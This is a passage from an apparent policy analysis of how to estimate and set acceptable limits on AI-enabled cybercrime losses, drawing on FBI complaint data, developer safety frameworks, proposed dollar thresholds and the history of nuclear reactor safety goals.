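The 2025 records do not confirm or refute any of the models. Murray and colleagues did not estimate how many attackers would adopt AI, so their model is consistent with almost any outcome. GovAI estimated total losses but did not predict an increase, and its estimate is too uncertain to reveal one. The Berkeley researchers have not yet filled in the values in their network.

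One possible test compares types of crime for which a model predicts different amounts of uplift. If people simply become more willing to report crime, both types should rise by a similar proportion, and dividing one by the other removes the effect:

relative change = growth in the type with more predicted uplift / growth in the type with less

Complaints to the FBI grew by a factor of 1.155 for business email compromise and 1.144 for ransomware, a ratio of 1.01. Chance variation in the counts alone gives a 95% range of about 0.96 to 1.06, so there is no sign that email fraud grew faster. If SaferAI were right to rank email fraud above ransomware and many criminals in both groups had adopted AI, the ratio should be well above 1. Police action can also change the ratio if it affects one crime more than the other. For example, American and foreign authorities disrupted the BlackSuit ransomware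 group in 2025, which may have reduced ransomware without affecting email fraud. That would raise the ratio, so it can't explain why the ratio is so close to 1, but slow adoption of AI by email fraudsters could.

Modellers could also publish forecasts for specific years. If ransomware complaints to the FBI rise by another 14%, there will be about 4,130 in 2026. Someone who expects AI to add a third to that number would forecast about 5,500. Forecasters would have to state in advance how many gangs will use AI, or they could blame a wrong forecast on slow adoption. The FBI published its 2025 figures in April 2026, so the 2026 figures may come out in spring 2027. A single year would be weak evidence, because a change in reporting could easily add several hundred complaints. Forecasts for several types of crime over several years would be more convincing.

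The most direct test would require companies to share incident data. AI developers can see which accounts asked for help with an attack but often can't tell whether it succeeded, while victims and insurers know what an attack cost but usually not whether the attacker used AI. Investigators could match the two sets of records using the technical traces that attackers leave. Anthropic already shares such traces with partners in government and industry. Investigators could then compare the success rates of attacks with and without AI, and the damage they cause. More capable gangs may be quicker to adopt AI, so the fairest comparison would track the same gangs before and after they started using it.

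## Whether the estimates can set a limit on acceptable cyber risk

Even a perfect estimate of the harm from an AI system would not determine whether to release it. If everyone agreed that a system would add $1 billion a year to losses from cyberattacks, someone would still have to decide whether its benefits justified those losses. Risk tolerance, the amount of harm a decision-maker is prepared to accept, depends on values as well as facts, so people who trust the same risk model can disagree about it.

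### Who decides

For now, developers mostly decide for themselves how much cyber risk is acceptable by setting capability thresholds, and few state a tolerance in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 0% for stating its tolerance, because the developer's framework refers only to "severe public safety risks", without an amount of harm or a probability.

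A developer can also go without a threshold. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anthropic's safety policy used to list cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but put off setting a threshold for them, and the February 2026 version dropped the category without setting one. Two months later, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk, which committed it to extra safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, released the same month, completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts, compared with two for GPT-5.5. Because Anthropic had no cyber threshold, it could still take precautions but no earlier commitment required them.

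Developers know the most about their systems, but they also profit from releasing them, and most victims of cybercrime are not their customers, which is a good reason for someone else to set the limit. Touzet and colleagues describe an arrangement in which developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a tolerance fixed in advance. They leave the level of that tolerance to policymakers. By contrast, companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must model systemic risks and must also set and justify their own criteria for accepting them.

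### The limits that people have proposed

The most common figure is $1 billion in damage. Two laws on AI developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, define a catastrophic risk as one that could cause that much damage or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. xAI's framework uses the same dollar figure. These definitions set how severe an event must be but don't limit how likely it may be. An attack that would cause $1 billion in damage and has a 1% chance of happening each year adds $10 million to the expected annual loss. A million frauds a year costing $1,000 each add $1 billion, though none of them meets the dollar threshold.

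*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* comes closest to setting a limit on expected harm. It uses $1 billion a year of added loss as a reference, though it acknowledges that the two laws are about single incidents. It estimates that public access to a system as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year, before subtracting any benefit to defenders. To stay within $1 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of its level under public release (1 / 67.9). For a limit of $500 million, it would have to be 0.74%.

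Nearly all of the inputs are the researchers' own judgments, but the finding that public release would exceed the limit is fairly robust. The calculation uses GovAI's estimate of $500 billion in annual cybercrime losses, and even with the low figure of $100 billion, the added loss would be $13.6 billion. The finding is robust partly because the limit is so low. A 0.2% increase in losses of $500 billion, or about $1 billion, would reach it, so almost any system that helped ordinary criminals would fail. The result for release to vetted customers is much less certain. It is within the limit with the central baseline, but too close to the limit to judge near the top of GovAI's range.

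The paper therefore proposes a trigger for extra safeguards that doesn't depend on the dollar figure. A system would need them once it completed AISI's whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computation. This means the lower end of a confidence interval must be above zero, and with the kind of interval the paper specifies, a single completion is always enough. The number of attempts therefore matters a lot. A system that succeeds 2% of the time would have an 18% chance of triggering the rule in 10 attempts and an 87% chance in 100. Under the paper's proposal, testers would fix the number in advance.

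### How nuclear power got its safety goals

SaferAI hopes that AI will follow the example of nuclear power, where a heavily criticised first estimate eventually led to numerical safety goals. That estimate, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975), took three years, involved 60 people and cost about $4 million. SaferAI spent eight weeks and about $10,000 on the human estimates for its one ransomware scenario.

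American commercial reactors of the type in the study had operated for some 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, so the researchers could not measure an accident rate. Instead, they worked out which sequences of failures could melt a reactor's fuel and estimated how likely each was. They concluded that a person living near a reactor had a 1 in 5 billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident, and that other accidents and natural disasters were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than 100 nuclear plants were. The study put the uncertainty in its probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. It left the judgment of whether the risk was acceptable to "a broader segment of society".

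A review group chaired by Harold Lewis (1979) praised the study's general method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. The group concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in those probabilities, partly because the data were inadequate and partly because nobody could quantify failures with a common cause. It also found that the executive summary could give readers misplaced confidence in the numbers.

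In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data, and it supported wider use of the method. A search of the staff's past work found three cases that needed to be reviewed again. In one, the staff had used the study's overall probability of a meltdown as a benchmark for a proposed safety objective.

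Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility because the study had identified the weaknesses that led to it. The accident supported the study's account of how accidents happen, but one accident could not show that the estimated total was right. The study's recovery was not inevitable, according to the same article.

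Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, traces the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) safety goals to the recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. Under the goals, which the NRC adopted in 1986, nuclear plants were to impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986). The NRC expressed this as two numerical limits. For an average person near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the surrounding population, the risk of cancer death from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of cancer death from all other causes. The goals were not a regulation, but they influenced later regulatory decisions.

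Many industry commenters had wanted 1% instead. No accident model could have settled this tenfold difference, because the disagreement was about how much risk the public should bear.

A poor estimate can be good enough to show that a safety goal is met if it falls far below the limit. The 1975 study estimated an American's annual risk of dying in any accident at 1 in 1,600, so a goal of 0.1% of that risk is 1 in 1.6 million. The study's estimate for reactors was about 3,000 times lower than this, so it could have been too low by a factor of 1,000 and the plants would still have met the goal. A similar limit for AI, set at 0.1% of cybercrime losses, would be $500 million a year using GovAI's central estimate of those losses, and between $100 million and $1 billion across its range. SaferAI's estimates of total losses from small-business ransomware alone, with the AI of late 2025, run from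 $9 million to $1.7 billion. That range extends both below and above the limit, so it does little to show whether AI would meet it.

### Where the comparison with reactors fails

Engineers can use tests and operating records to estimate how often a pump or valve fails, and then calculate how often several fail together. Lewis's group found that even estimates based on such data had error bounds that were far too narrow. Cyberattack modellers have hardly any equivalent data, so they rely on experts to estimate quantities that nuclear engineers can partly measure.

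Reactors also have no adversary that adapts to the safety measures. In a cyberattack, a gang that can no longer get in by email may look for a software flaw instead. Touzet and colleagues point out that this adaptation quickly makes models built on past data obsolete. AI developers also replace their systems within months, while a reactor design stays in use for decades and its operators keep adding to the record of what goes wrong.

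The nuclear example therefore supports SaferAI's more modest claim that writing down the steps and numbers helps people find weaknesses and argue about them productively. It gives much less reason to expect cyber models to become accurate enough to enforce a limit.

### A decision with a limit of $1 billion

Suppose a regulator allows an AI system to add no more than $1 billion a year to the losses from certain attacks, which cost $2 billion a year without AI. Modellers think the system would multiply the losses by a factor M, but they aren't sure what M is. They give it a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.4 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. (All of these figures are invented.) Then

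added loss = $2 billion × (M − 1)

The median added loss is $2 billion × 0.4 = $0.8 billion. The mean of M is 1.4 × e^(0.5²/2), or about 1.59, which makes the mean added loss about $1.17 billion. The added loss exceeds the limit if M is above 1.5, and the chance of that is

P(M > 1.5) = 1 − Φ(ln(1.5 / 1.4) / 0.5) ≈ 45%

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

Whether the system passes depends on how the regulator wrote the rule:

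| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Median added loss of at most $1 billion | $0.8 billion | Pass |
| Mean added loss of at most $1 billion | $1.17 billion | Fail |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion below 50% | 45% | Pass |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion below 5% | 45% | Fail |

The first and third rules are the same, because the median is below the limit exactly when the chance of exceeding the limit is below 50%. Neither rule accounts for how large losses above the limit could be.

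Touzet and colleagues describe two measures that banks use for a similar problem with their investments. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a bank expects not to exceed, with a given confidence such as 95%. Conditional Value-at-Risk is the average loss in the remaining cases. In the example, these would be $4.4 billion and $6 billion, which would give a regulator a much better idea of the worst outcomes than the 45% does.

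For a limit on expected harm, the mean is the best choice. If the estimates are sound, a regulator who approves many systems will see total losses close to the sum of their means, whereas the sum of the medians would omit much of the damage. Rare disasters may need a separate rule, but the 5% rule would be very strict here. A system with a median M of 1 is one the modellers think is as likely to reduce losses as to increase them. If they were equally unsure about it, it would still have a 21% chance of exceeding the limit, and the regulator would reject it because of their uncertainty.

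The mean rule has a different weakness, because a developer can pass it by claiming to be more certain. If the log standard deviation were 0.3 instead of 0.5, with the same median, the mean added loss would fall to $0.93 billion and the system would pass. A baseline of $1.6 billion instead of $2 billion would have nearly the same effect. Auditors would therefore have to check the ranges and the baseline as carefully as the best guesses, especially since the *Reactor Safety Study* understated its uncertainty even though it had no test to pass.

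A regulator can make its verdict less sensitive to the estimate by using two limits. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a regulator could apply the principle, which Touzet and colleagues describe in aviation, of reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

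If the limits for AI were $10 billion and $100 million, also a hundredfold apart, the example system's median and mean would both fall between them. The system would have about a 0.2% chance of exceeding the upper limit. The developer could release it but would have to keep adding safeguards as long as they were worth their cost. Such limits work less well for estimates as uncertain as SaferAI's, whose 200-fold range for small-business ransomware is wider than the gap between the limits.

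### Dividing the limit among developers

A nuclear regulator can set a limit for each plant because shutting a plant removes its risk of a meltdown. But criminals can use several AI systems, or replace one with another. If five developers each release a system that adds $800 million a year in losses, and different criminals use each one, every developer meets a $1 billion limit while total losses rise by $4 billion a year.

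The regulator could allow each developer $200 million, but an equal share would be strict for a company with hundreds of millions of harmless users and lenient for a small one. The share would also have to shrink whenever a new company entered the market. Governments could instead issue tradable permits, as they sometimes do for pollution, but nobody can yet measure how much cybercrime one AI system causes the way they can measure emissions from a chimney.

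The opposite problem arises when criminals find the systems interchangeable. Suppose either of two systems would add $800 million of harm a year, and both together would add the same amount. Each developer can truthfully say that withdrawing its system would prevent no harm, but withdrawing both would prevent $800 million a year. Shapley attribution, which SaferAI uses to divide a change in loss among its risk factors, would assign $400 million to each system. These shares add up to the total, but to calculate them the regulator would have to know how readily criminals switch between systems.

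*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that many developers assess a new system's marginal risk against different baselines, so two companies' figures may not be comparable even if both are accurate.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer acting alone should consider what attackers would use if it withheld its system, because that determines how much harm it can prevent. A regulator that can bind every developer should compare the losses with those expected if none of the systems were available. The regulator's baseline should still include freely downloadable systems, since nobody can recall the copies.

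*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes the same minimum trigger for every developer, which avoids dividing the limit among them. Developers could no longer use a competitor's weaker rules as an excuse, but the trigger doesn't cap the total harm. A developer could also meet the 1.5% target for attackers' access and hardly reduce losses if the attackers it shut out moved to another company's system. Someone would still need to enforce the trigger, since SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, not for missing a common standard.

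### Counting the benefits to defenders

The $67.9 billion estimate assumes that AI gives defenders no help. About 73% of it, or $49.65 billion, comes from phishing, email fraud and ordinary malware, where *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes defensive AI as most mature. If defenders prevented half of this harm, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and preventing all of it would still leave $18.25 billion, far above the limit.

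That calculation leaves the losses from skilled attackers unchanged, which seems too pessimistic because an AI system that can find unknown flaws for an intelligence service can also find them for the company that has to fix them. The paper acknowledges that its conclusion would need to be reconsidered if AI also helped stop skilled intruders.

Even with a better estimate of the defensive benefits, regulators would have to decide whether to subtract them from the harm when applying the limit. Suppose a system adds $1.5 billion in losses for small businesses and saves large companies $1 billion, because they can afford to use it for defence. The net increase is $500 million, so the system would pass a $1 billion limit on net harm but fail the same limit on gross harm. Whether people would approve it depends on whether they think savings for large companies can offset losses for small businesses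 that did not choose the risk. A regulator could report both figures and require the developer to help small businesses use the system defensively.

AI systems also have benefits unrelated to security, such as faster programming or medical research. Societies often tolerate large harms to get such benefits. The *Reactor Safety Study* listed 55,791 American deaths from motor vehicles in 1969, yet few people proposed banning cars. A limit based only on cyber harm could block a system whose benefits far outweigh the damage. But if any general benefit can offset the damage, a developer with a popular product could justify almost any amount of cybercrime.

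### What relative estimates are enough for

Many decisions don't require anyone to know the total loss. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find where new tests would reduce uncertainty most and which steps in an attack safeguards should target. These uses depend mainly on comparisons:

| Decision | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Which stage of an attack to defend first | The order of the stages |
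| Which of two safeguards to use against one kind of attack | Which prevents the larger share of the loss |
| Which test to run next | Which unknown contributes most to the uncertainty |
| Which kind of attack to work on first | The ratio of losses between scenarios |
| Whether a safeguard is worth its cost | The loss it prevents, in dollars |
| Whether a system meets a limit on added harm | The total added loss across all the attacks the limit covers |

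Comparisons within one scenario are the safest, because many errors cancel out. If the number of ransomware gangs is twice SaferAI's estimate, a safeguard that prevents 30% of the loss and another that prevents 10% both save twice as much as expected, and the first is still better. In SaferAI's results for small-business ransomware, more attacks without AI fail at privilege escalation than at lateral movement, but the order is reversed with the AI of late 2025. A company could use that to decide where to improve its defences without relying on any of the dollar figures.

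Comparisons between scenarios are more prone to error. A developer choosing between a filter for phishing requests and one for exploit code has to compare losses from two different crimes, and an error in one baseline skews the comparison because it doesn't affect the other. The simulated experts also gave overly narrow ranges, which distorted the estimates for some scenarios more than others.

The last two decisions in the table require absolute figures, and a limit on total harm is the most demanding. Murray and colleagues write that models must cover enough of the possible risks before anyone can use them to decide whether to develop or release a system. SaferAI's nine scenarios leave out many kinds of cybercrime, such as investment fraud. A reliable estimate from those nine alone could show that a system exceeds a limit, but it could not show that a system is within the limit, because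 it would omit harm from other kinds of cybercrime.
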